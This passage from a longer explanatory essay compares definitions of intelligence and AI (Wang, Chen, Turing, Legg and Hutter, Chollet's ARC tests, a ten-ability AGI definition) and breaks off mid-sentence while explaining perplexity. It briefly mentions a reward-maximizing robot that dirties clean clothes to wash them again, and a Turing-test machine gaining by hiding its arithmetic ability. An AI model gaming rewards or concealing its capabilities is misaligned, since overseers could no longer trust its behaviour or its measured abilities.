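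If AI is defined by capability, as solving problems that only human minds can solve, then a problem stops needing intelligence as soon as a computer solves it, and AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet". Counting every problem a computer solves as AI avoids this, but makes AI the same as automation. Wang adds that people hesitate to call a program intelligent if it simply tries every possibility, even when it always finds the answer.

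The choice of goal also affects what people expect from AI. Computers keep solving more problems while people's abilities stay roughly the same, so on a capability definition machines will probably become more intelligent than people. Wang thinks that a definition based on principles rules out a "superintelligence" beyond our comprehension, because we could comprehend any machine built on principles we understand. But understanding how a machine works doesn't always let us predict what it will do. Programmers write the rules that chess programs follow and still cannot predict their moves. Wang also says that intelligence comes in degrees and that some systems adapt more efficiently than others, so by his own definition a machine could be far more intelligent than any person.

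### Bees, composers and a big tent

*A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020), one of the commentaries on Wang's article in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts Wang's definition as one among many but not as the definition for the whole field. Stone holds a "big tent" view, in which researchers with different aims and working definitions belong to one field and benefit from one another. He prefers to define AI as a science and a set of technologies that are inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act but usually work quite differently.

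Stone's definition would be nearly useless for designing NARS, since it doesn't favour any design. But it would suit an editor deciding whether a paper belongs in an AI journal, and Wang agrees that editors need a definition that follows what AI researchers actually do. So the two definitions can coexist. Wang and Stone mainly disagree about whether the variety of definitions is healthy. Wang thinks it leaves researchers without shared standards for measuring progress, while Stone thinks a field that investigates many features of intelligence needs many working definitions.

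Stone also objects that Wang's definition is not exact, because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand "adapt to its environment" and "insufficient knowledge and resources". Length alone is a weak objection, since many good definitions in mathematics depend on pages of earlier ones. But some cases remain hard to decide even with the explanation. For example, a chatbot seems to adapt when it does a task better because of what a user told it an hour ago, but its internal settings normally stay fixed after training, which suggests a fixed ability.

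Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, look for intelligent creatures that the definition leaves out. Their "Resilient Expert" knows so much and has so many backup methods that its knowledge and resources are rarely insufficient. A bee, for example, can navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarization of light when the sky is overcast, or tracking its own speed and direction. Their "Fragile Genius" copes badly when knowledge and resources run short but is brilliant at something, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably eat or get dressed. Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can do.

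The composer is a weaker counterexample to Wang's definition than the bee. Nobody knows a procedure for writing a great symphony, so composers work with insufficient knowledge in Wang's sense, and they learn from what they have already written. Crosby and Shevlin admit that the bee's navigation is only one task and that Wang's assumption concerns a creature's whole situation. But they think we can imagine an expert with ample knowledge of everything, and that we would still call it intelligent.

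Wang's 2022 paper contains an answer to them, though it wasn't written as a reply. Wang calls what such an expert has "skill". He writes S(t) for how well a system solves problems at time t and S′(t) for how fast that is improving, and he considers intelligence closer to S′(t). Suppose a program scores 90 on a set of problems today and 90 again next month, while a person scores 60 and then 75. The program is more skilled, but in Wang's view the person is more intelligent, and at the same rate will catch up in another month.

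This captures something we care about when we hire a trainee, but it would seem to leave an expert who has learned everything there is to learn with no intelligence, because they can't improve. Scores also have ceilings. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can gain only five points, so comparing rates of improvement is fair only between systems that start from similar levels or have similar room to improve.

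Wang's online book comes closer to what Crosby and Shevlin wanted. Its *Intelligent System* chapter describes intelligence as a form of adaptation driven by experience, defined as the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources. Achieving goals normally requires some success, whereas trying to achieve them counts under the 2019 definition.

### Chen's six candidates

Chen uses Carnap's requirements to judge six definitions of intelligence for one purpose, comparing people with AI systems. The definitions are IQ, solving complex problems, maximizing rewards, adapting to the environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He checks fruitfulness by asking whether researchers could test for the attribute at a reasonable cost, and whether someone who does better on the test is also likely to do better in similar situations outside it.

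Chen thinks that IQ has been very fruitful in the study of people, and that it has a clear procedure and a strong connection to school achievement, but he rejects it as a universal definition of intelligence. Infants, animals and people who can't communicate with an examiner get no score, however intelligent they are. The scale is based on the spread of human scores, so a large advance by a program may look tiny, such as a rise from 50 to 55. A separate scale for machines could fix this, but then an IQ of 130 would mean different things for a person and a program.

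The most serious problem is that a program's makers can train it on questions like those in the test. Chen imagines two programs, A and B, of which only A was trained on such questions. A may get the higher score even if B is better at everything else. Wang explains that this matters less for people because they are born with fairly similar abilities, so those who solve more problems have usually learned more efficiently. Computers do not start out alike, and one that does well on an IQ test may be unable to do or learn anything else.

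Chen also marks I.Q. down on simplicity, partly because testers have to assume that the special abilities in different subtests cancel out. This criticism is less convincing, because testers need that assumption only to argue that the score reveals a common factor, not to define intelligence as the score.

Each of the other definitions has trouble with at least one requirement. "Complex" is inexact, because a problem that is hard for a person may be easy for a computer. Chen argues that if intelligence is efficient learning, people become less intelligent as they grow up, since many studies find that children learn better than adults. If intelligence is maximizing rewards, a robot that earns rewards for washing clothes might dirty clean ones to wash them again. People and programs may also value the same reward differently. For example, someone playing a puzzle game might give up points to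 have more fun, while a program plays only for points.

Chen rejects adaptation as a definition of intelligence because it is too broad, since some viruses can infect several species and microscopic animals called tardigrades can survive freezing. These examples count against many definitions based on adaptation, but not against Wang's, which includes only what an individual learns from its own experience.

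Chen finds prediction the most promising of the six but thinks it doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. Someone could correctly forecast a flood and still stay in the basement. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions. This addresses the flood example, but it seems to bring back the problem with rewards, because we would need a way to compare a benefit to a person with a benefit to a program.

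### Two purposes, two rankings

A small example shows how the purpose affects the result. The first purpose is to place pupils in classes according to how much help they need. The second is to judge whether a person or a program would cope better with work that neither has done before. In the table, each of three definitions gets 0 to 3 points for each of Carnap's requirements. The points are rough judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

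| Purpose | Definition of intelligence | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing pupils | Test score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Placing pupils | Ability to achieve goals in many environments | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Placing pupils | Wang's definition | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Person and program | Test score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Person and program | Ability to achieve goals in many environments | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
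| Person and program | Wang's definition | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

For placing pupils, the test score is the best definition because a school can obtain it for every child and it predicts grades fairly well. The ability to achieve goals in many environments is closer to what parents mean by intelligence, but no school can watch each child in many environments. Wang's definition is the least useful here because every pupil has to adapt with too little knowledge and time, and the definition gives the school no practical way to rank them. As Wang himself explains, psychologists use the word mainly to distinguish people from one another, so they leave out whatever all people share.

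The test score falls to last place for comparing a person with a program, because the program may have practised the questions and its score may not show what else it can do. A tester using the goal-based definition would at least have to try many kinds of task. That definition gets only one point for exactness because its ordinary wording doesn't specify which tasks, and nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's formula. Wang's definition gets three points for fruitfulness because a tester using it would have to measure improvement, which matters most when the work is new. If an employer only wanted the program to keep doing a job it already did well, improvement would matter much less, and the definition might deserve one point instead.

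Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum, with weights that each researcher chooses. If fruitfulness counts double, Wang's definition and the one based on goals tie at 11 for the second purpose. If it counts triple, Wang's wins by 14 to 13. Carnap would consider simplicity only if the definitions were otherwise about equal. With simplicity left out, they tie at 6, so the definition based on goals wins because it is simpler. For placing pupils, the test score ranks first under all of these rules.

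Under Chen's stricter rule, a good definition must not be seriously deficient in any of the four. If one point counts as a serious deficiency, all three definitions fail for comparing a person with a program. A researcher who follows this rule then has to look for another definition, as Chen did, while one who adds up points can use the definition with the highest total.

### Does a new definition change the subject?

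In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. He argued that a more exact concept designed for science doesn't help someone puzzled by an everyday concept, just as a physiology textbook doesn't help someone who sighs and says they wish they understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs. A special tool is better for some jobs, such as the microtome biologists use to cut very thin slices for the microscope, but they can use one and still keep the pocketknife.

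Which of them is right depends on the question. Suppose a father asks whether his daughter is intelligent. If he wants to know whether she could keep up in a faster class, her test score is relevant and probably more reliable than his own impression. If he wants to know whether the strange questions she asks at dinner show any insight, the score is as irrelevant as Strawson's physiology textbook.

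Carnap's similarity requirement partly protects against changing the subject. It rules out defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is Chen's example, however exact and simple that definition would be. But Carnap did not say how much similarity is enough, and neither does Wang. Strawson's objection is strongest when people use the new concept to answer a question about the old one, as newspaper readers did when they took a mental age of fourteen to mean a childish mind.

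### Waiting for a definition to prove fruitful

Chen admits that we can't know how fruitful a definition is until we see how many scientific theories connect with it. The most important requirement therefore seems useless to anyone who has to choose a definition now. Chen's two checks reduce the problem, because researchers can find out fairly soon whether a test is practical to run and whether its results hold up elsewhere. For example, Chen rejects defining intelligence as the total electrical activity in the brain over some period, because this would be hard to test with present technology.

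Researchers can also adopt a definition provisionally and change their minds, as Carnap's psychologists did. Stone's big tent helps here, because a field that tries several definitions at once does not depend on guessing correctly which will succeed. Since Wang first published his definition in 1995, the most capable AI systems have come from deep learning, which trains large networks on examples. Wang contrasted this method with NARS because deep learning had trouble learning continually as new data arrived. The record so far counts against his definition as a guide to building capable machines, though the definition could still prove fruitful for understanding how minds cope with limited knowledge.

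Even a long record of results can mislead, because a definition that guides a thousand researchers will usually produce more results than one that guides ten, whatever its merits. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) cites research on common standards which found that people increasingly take a measure for granted as organizations arrange their work around it. So when we compare what two definitions have produced, we should also ask how much effort went into each.

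### Who chooses the purpose?

If a definition is good only for a purpose, somebody has to choose the purpose, and that choice involves values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that rivals human intelligence across many tasks. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Calling someone intelligent usually describes what they can do and expresses approval of it, so people who define the word also have to decide which abilities deserve approval.

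Their taxonomy shows such decisions throughout published definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives less importance to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. Some definitions exclude physical tasks, while others require a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Many treat intelligence as skill at achieving any goal, but one could also count the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. Developers who adopted that definition might build machines that question their instructions.

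Even a definition meant only to provide a common language can involve such choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss a proposal for levels of AGI that is intended to compare models, assess risks and measure progress. These purposes may call for different standards. A standard for measuring progress might give most weight to useful work, while a standard for assessing risk would need to cover dangerous abilities that no customer wants. People who disagree about which risks are worst would also want different standards.

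*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) extends the argument to the whole field. It holds that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give good reasons for their goals and for who should set them.

Choosing a definition is still not merely a matter of taste. Once a school decides to look for children who need extra help, evidence can show which definition identifies them. A definition should also leave some questions open, whatever anyone's values are. For example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that a definition of AGI should not require humanlike thinking, because only research can show whether machines need it to match human results.

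The choice of definition still depends on values when a school has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Suppose 20 children in a year group need extra help. If the school defines need by a low test score, it misses 5 of them and wrongly selects 5 others. If it also counts any child whose teacher is worried, it misses only 1 but wrongly selects 20. The first definition leads to 10 mistakes and the second to 21, but the second is better if missing a child who needs help is more than 3.75 times as bad as selecting one who doesn't. Researchers can count the mistakes, but the school and the parents have to decide how bad each kind is.

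## How have different definitions led to different tests of machine intelligence?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that relying on the ordinary meaning of "think" to answer "Can machines think?" would mean settling the question by opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the article, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. People now call this version the Turing test.

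Turing's imitation game turned a vague question into one that people could try to settle by experiment. Because the players type their messages, a machine needs no human voice or skin, and the interrogator judges only its intellectual abilities. The test is also broad, since the interrogator can bring up almost anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but a machine can do better on this test by hiding its ability at arithmetic, since instant and perfect answers would give it away.

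Turing knew that a machine might think in a way very different from people and so play his game badly. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays well. That is a good answer if we only want to show that a machine can think. It does not help researchers compare machines, because a program that discovers proofs but converses poorly would rank below one that only chats.

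The result also depends on the interrogator. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them after five minutes. An interrogator who knew the usual weaknesses of chatbots, or who had an hour instead of five minutes, would do better. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) complains that the Turing test leaves the task of defining intelligence to unreliable judges who have no clear definition themselves. He adds that Turing meant the game mainly as a device in a philosophical argument. Turing's article supports this reading, since he was asking whether we can imagine computers that would do well at the game. Turing also admitted that he could not drop the original question altogether, because people would disagree about whether the game was a fair replacement for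 it.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on resemblance to people. Their formula adds up an agent's expected rewards across environments, weighting each environment by 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. An example with two environments and two agents shows how much the weights matter.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
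|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The scores are

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{4} + \frac{0.1}{32} \approx 0.228$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.5}{4} + \frac{1.0}{32} \approx 0.156$$

Agent A wins, although it is nearly helpless in the complex environment. If both environments counted equally, B would win with an average of 0.75 to A's 0.5. B would also win under the formula if the complex environment needed only 3 bits, with a score of 0.25 to A's 0.24 (approximately).

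There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all the same weight. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already reward this preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. An examiner would mark 58 wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

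Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure in which every action earns the highest possible reward. Its K is high, but even an agent that does nothing earns the maximum reward. B's success in the complex environment might therefore be less impressive than it looks, and the formula has no separate term for difficulty.

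*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects its use of Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that Occam's razor makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a K of 100 or less, although almost all environments have a K above 100. This matters less if agents that do well in simple environments usually do well in complex ones too, because the simple ones then work like a sample. But Deep Blue does well at chess and badly almost everywhere else, and agents can also be specialized in the opposite way.

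The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Suppose another language describes the complex environment in 2 bits and the simple one in 5. The weights swap, and B now scores higher, by about 0.27 to 0.05. A theorem limits the difference in K between two languages to a fixed number of bits, but a difference of only 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of eight. Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of language could change the order of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. Eight years later Hutter was less confident. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of language.

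Even after we choose a programming language, nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones by running them. Some of them never stop, and no procedure can always distinguish these from programs that are just slow. Universal intelligence is therefore exact and extremely broad, but it is not an operational definition.

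### An approximation that people can run

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a test by generating environments at random. They built each environment as a program in a very simple language with eight basic instructions, adding random symbols until the program was complete. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular 2-bit program comes up a quarter of the time and a particular 5-bit program one time in 32. Because shorter programs come up more often, the sampling weights the environments without the tester having to calculate K.

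Each program then serves as an environment that receives the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The agent's score is its average reward across many programs. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

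They tested most of their agents on 10,000 samples. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order they expected. From lowest to highest, these were a random agent, an agent that only tracked which action had the highest average reward, several learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, which builds a more elaborate model of its surroundings. With shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its advantage because it learns slowly. The original definition does not limit how long an agent may take to learn.

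The test is also narrow in other ways. It leaves out environments that take a long time to compute, and it uses only one language. Legg and Veness got similar results after small changes to that language, but they had not tried a different one. They considered the scores sensible because the agents they already thought more intelligent scored higher. Psychologists first checked Binet's scale in a similar way, against teachers' judgements. Such a check can expose a bad test, but it doesn't show which agent is more intelligent when experts have no clear expectation.

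Another group made a test from environments with only three, six or nine possible states. People did no better on it than a simple program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people. The test had probably lost too much of the breadth that made the original definition attractive, so it would be odd to conclude that the program was as intelligent as the people.

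### Buying skill

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks a universal scale is the wrong aim. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but nobody is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking is also specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route. He therefore recommends measuring AI by tasks that matter to people, with human performance as the standard.

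His main complaint is that AI researchers had been measuring skill. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer this about a machine, because its makers can give it skill by building in knowledge of the task, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI trained a program on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

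Chollet's extreme example is a program that only stores past situations and looks up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game but would have almost no ability to deal with anything new, so its high score would reflect how much data its makers had.

He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what a system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how much the tasks differ from its training. His formula has several versions and many symbols, but the contribution of one task is roughly

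$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

"Value" is how much we care about the task, and "skill" is the level that the system reaches. "Generalization difficulty" is the share of a good solution that someone could not work out from the simplest program that does perfectly in training. Suppose two programs reach the same level at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first has 0.1 of prior knowledge and needs 0.2 of experience, so its fraction is 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second has 0.5 of prior knowledge and needs 0.7 of experience, so its fraction is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. The first program is four times as intelligent on this task because it reached the same level with less prior knowledge and less experience.

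Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly either, because Chollet also defines them by the lengths of shortest programs. He says that he wants his definition to be useful for research, and that it is not the "one true" definition. To make it useful for research, he needed a test.

### The ARC tasks

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and in each pair the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then has to apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result. They get three attempts, and a nearly correct answer earns no marks.

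Chollet designed ARC around the parts of his definition. He controlled for prior knowledge by leaving out language and using only ideas that people have at birth or soon after, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He controlled for experience by giving only a few examples of each rule. He also wrote a different rule for each task and kept 200 tasks private, so that the tasks would require something new. But the score is the share of tasks that a system solves, with no adjustment for what the system already knew. ARC therefore measures skill, under conditions meant to make that skill hard to gain from prior knowledge or training alone.

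The conditions worked for several years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written rules, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 percent. In March 2025, the foundation introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with half a minute for the originals. The winner of that year's contest scored 24 percent, but commercial models soon did much better.

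The foundation suspects that some of this improvement came from training on puzzles like those in ARC. Developers can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and reasoned about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it does not show that the model had seen the private puzzles, or how much the training raised its score.

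The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of these tasks, but a typical person would not necessarily get full marks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that two people attempted the original private tasks, scored 97 and 98 percent, and together solved all of them. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each task, and the foundation kept the tasks that at least two people solved.

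### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with simple video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what the controls do, decide what would count as winning, and then win. This version also measures efficiency directly. If h is the number of actions that a good human player needed for a level and a is the number the AI used, the AI's score for that level is

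$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. At release, the highest-scoring leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent.

By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6 reached 99.95 percent in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent in November. GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5 percent on the original ARC and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

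Some of the jump may come from a change in the "harness", the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, the best score was 99.9 percent. On Bridgman's strict view, the two setups would measure two different intelligences. The higher score seems fairer in one respect for comparing Astra with people, because human players also remember why they made their earlier moves.

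The foundation had earlier decided to exclude harnesses from its official scores, because someone who knew the games could build a strategy for them into the harness. In one game, a specially designed harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but in another game the score stayed at 0 with the same harness. This objection does not apply to Astra's better harness, because it is a general feature of OpenAI's system.

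The same model can score very differently on the three versions of ARC. In November 2026 a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5 percent on the original test and 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. If all three measured the ability to learn new skills efficiently, we would not expect such a large difference. Perhaps the older puzzles had become easy to practise for, or perhaps exploring the games in ARC-AGI-3 requires abilities that the puzzles do not. Either way, a high score on the older versions is weak evidence of general learning ability.

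### Did success change the verdict or the test?

The better harness changed the conclusion about efficiency. On 96 percent of levels, Astra now used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity by this measure. It also admitted that it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines. That prediction could have been right, so its failure is informative.

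It did not change the verdict on AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and it said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system has this ability. Its position is consistent, because no collection of small games with fixed rules could show that a system can learn any human skill. Legg and Hutter's argument about randomness applies here too, so we should improve the tests and keep the definition.

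Nobody has said what would count as enough. The definition of AGI stays the same, since it refers to what people can learn. Although *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", it is the test that changes. The foundation chooses the test's content by a rule that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Similarly, a driving instructor might test a learner only on the manoeuvres that went badly last week. This would help them decide what to practise next, but the marks would understate how well the learner drives. For the same reason, a score of 0.5 percent on a new version of ARC does not mean that AI has 0.5 percent of human learning ability.

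ARC Prize is now considering tests of whether AI can improve itself and innovate without a fixed goal. Those abilities are important, but most people could not demonstrate them in a 90-minute session. Such a test would abandon the "easy for humans" half of the rule and compare machines with exceptional people or whole research teams. It would be clearer to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to call a system AGI. For example, the foundation could promise to do so if independent designers spent a year looking for tasks that most people can learn and the system can't, and found none.

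The answer also depends on which kind of efficiency matters. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, so people were much cheaper even though they used more actions. In his 2019 article, Chollet mentions computing time, energy and risk as other things a definition could count, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions.

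Counting actions also doesn't account for what a model knew before the game began. In 2019 Chollet wrote that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Astra learned from vast amounts of human writing and code, so it surely knows more than the basic ideas about objects and space that the games require. The foundation tries to make that knowledge useless by avoiding similarities with existing games. This helps, but the ARC-AGI-3 score still isn't divided by prior knowledge, as it would be under the 2019 formula.

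### A human test battery for machines

Gignac and Szodorai pair their abstract definition of intelligence with an operational one, which makes it easier to separate the idea from the test. The operational definition admits only novel, standardized tasks with agreed right answers. They define artificial intelligence in the same way, with computation in place of human perception and thought. ARC-AGI-3 fits the operational definition quite well, because its games are new to the player and everyone can agree on whether the player has won. The standardization requirement is harder to meet, since two harnesses gave scores 37 points apart.

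The requirement of novelty also limits what ordinary AI benchmarks can show. Gignac and Szodorai argue that if developers train a system on the kind of task they later test it on, a high score shows achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, as with a school examination. But their definition does not specify which novel tasks to use. A battery of only grid puzzles and one of only logic problems could both satisfy it yet rank two systems differently.

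*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It selects ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of broad and narrow abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability has a weight of 10 percent, so a score of 100 percent means AGI. The results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were as follows.

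| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, which includes tasks such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Few well-educated adults have a profile like that. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. But their total is a sum, so GPT-5 loses only 10 points for having no lasting memory. If the weakest ability set the score, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero,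 which would suggest no progress in two years. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and let people grade a system with the best tests available at the time, whereas ARC uses a fixed set of questions. Without a fixed set, it is harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two careful graders could give the same model different totals. That would be unacceptable in a test used to place schoolchildren.

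Another problem is that psychologists worked out these ten abilities from correlations among people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that evidence from people cannot show whether the adapted tests measure the same property in a machine, or whether a score means the same thing for differently built systems. For example, a model that lacks memory may still be able to recall last week's grocery list if its developer gives it a file for saving notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and do not want to mistake them for the missing ability. A doctor would similarly say that a patient with amnesia who relies on a notebook still has amnesia. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants help with the shopping.

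*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers debated general intelligence in machines largely without reference to the research on human tests, which could have led them to these questions sooner. The debate over GPT-4 shows the result. In 2023 a group of researchers found that it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and described this as "sparks" of AGI. By the 2025 definition, GPT-4 was 27 percent of the way to AGI and had no ability to reason on the spot. The range of subjects impressed the 2023 group, but much of that range falls under knowledge, language and mathematics, three of the ten abilities in the 2025 definition.

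### One model under five definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a good case for comparing the definitions, because ARC Prize published such detailed results for it.

| Definition | How a tester would apply it | What follows for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | An interrogator tries to tell it from a person by typed conversation | Its ARC scores don't settle this, since the games involve no conversation |
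| Universal intelligence | Add up its expected rewards in every computable environment | Nobody can calculate its score |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Compare how fast it learns new tasks, allowing for prior knowledge | It learned most levels in fewer actions than the median person, but the score does not allow for prior knowledge |
| Success at novel standardized tasks | Give it new tasks with agreed right answers | It does extremely well on one kind of task, with the right harness |
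| The ten abilities of an educated adult | Grade each ability and add up the points | ARC is relevant mainly to one ability out of ten |

Hendrycks and colleagues count the original ARC challenge as part of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 points. A new model that scored all 10 and otherwise matched GPT-5 would have a total of 60, compared with GPT-5's 57. The same improvement could move a model from near the bottom of the ARC-AGI-3 table to the top. Astra has probably improved on GPT-5 in other ways too, so its total may be much higher than 60, but the ARC results alone cannot show that.

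These verdicts are mostly compatible. Astra can learn a small game in fewer moves than most people and still lack other abilities of an educated adult. The verdicts would conflict only if someone shortened them to "Astra is intelligent" or "Astra is not" without saying which definition they had used. A machine can come close to one of these goals while remaining far from another, as Wang's five kinds of AI would lead us to expect.

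## What happens when a definition of intelligence is written into a rule or contract?

A rule or contract that depends on a definition of intelligence usually needs a single answer about whether a machine meets it. Someone comparing definitions can report that GPT-6 Astra does well under one and less well under another. But if companies agree not to build machines above some level of intelligence, or if one company owes another money until somebody builds AGI, they have to be able to tell when that point has come. Some of them will also gain or lose depending on the answer.

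Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, that AI developers adopt common limits on their models, based partly on a number called perplexity. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming perplexity as a research tool but finding three drawbacks in it as a limit. OpenAI already had experience of this kind of problem, because its contract with Microsoft had for years depended on when it achieved AGI.

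### How to calculate perplexity

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives the first three words, and we check how much probability it gave to "chocolate" as the fourth. After repeating this for the other tokens, we take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse its sign, and work out the average:

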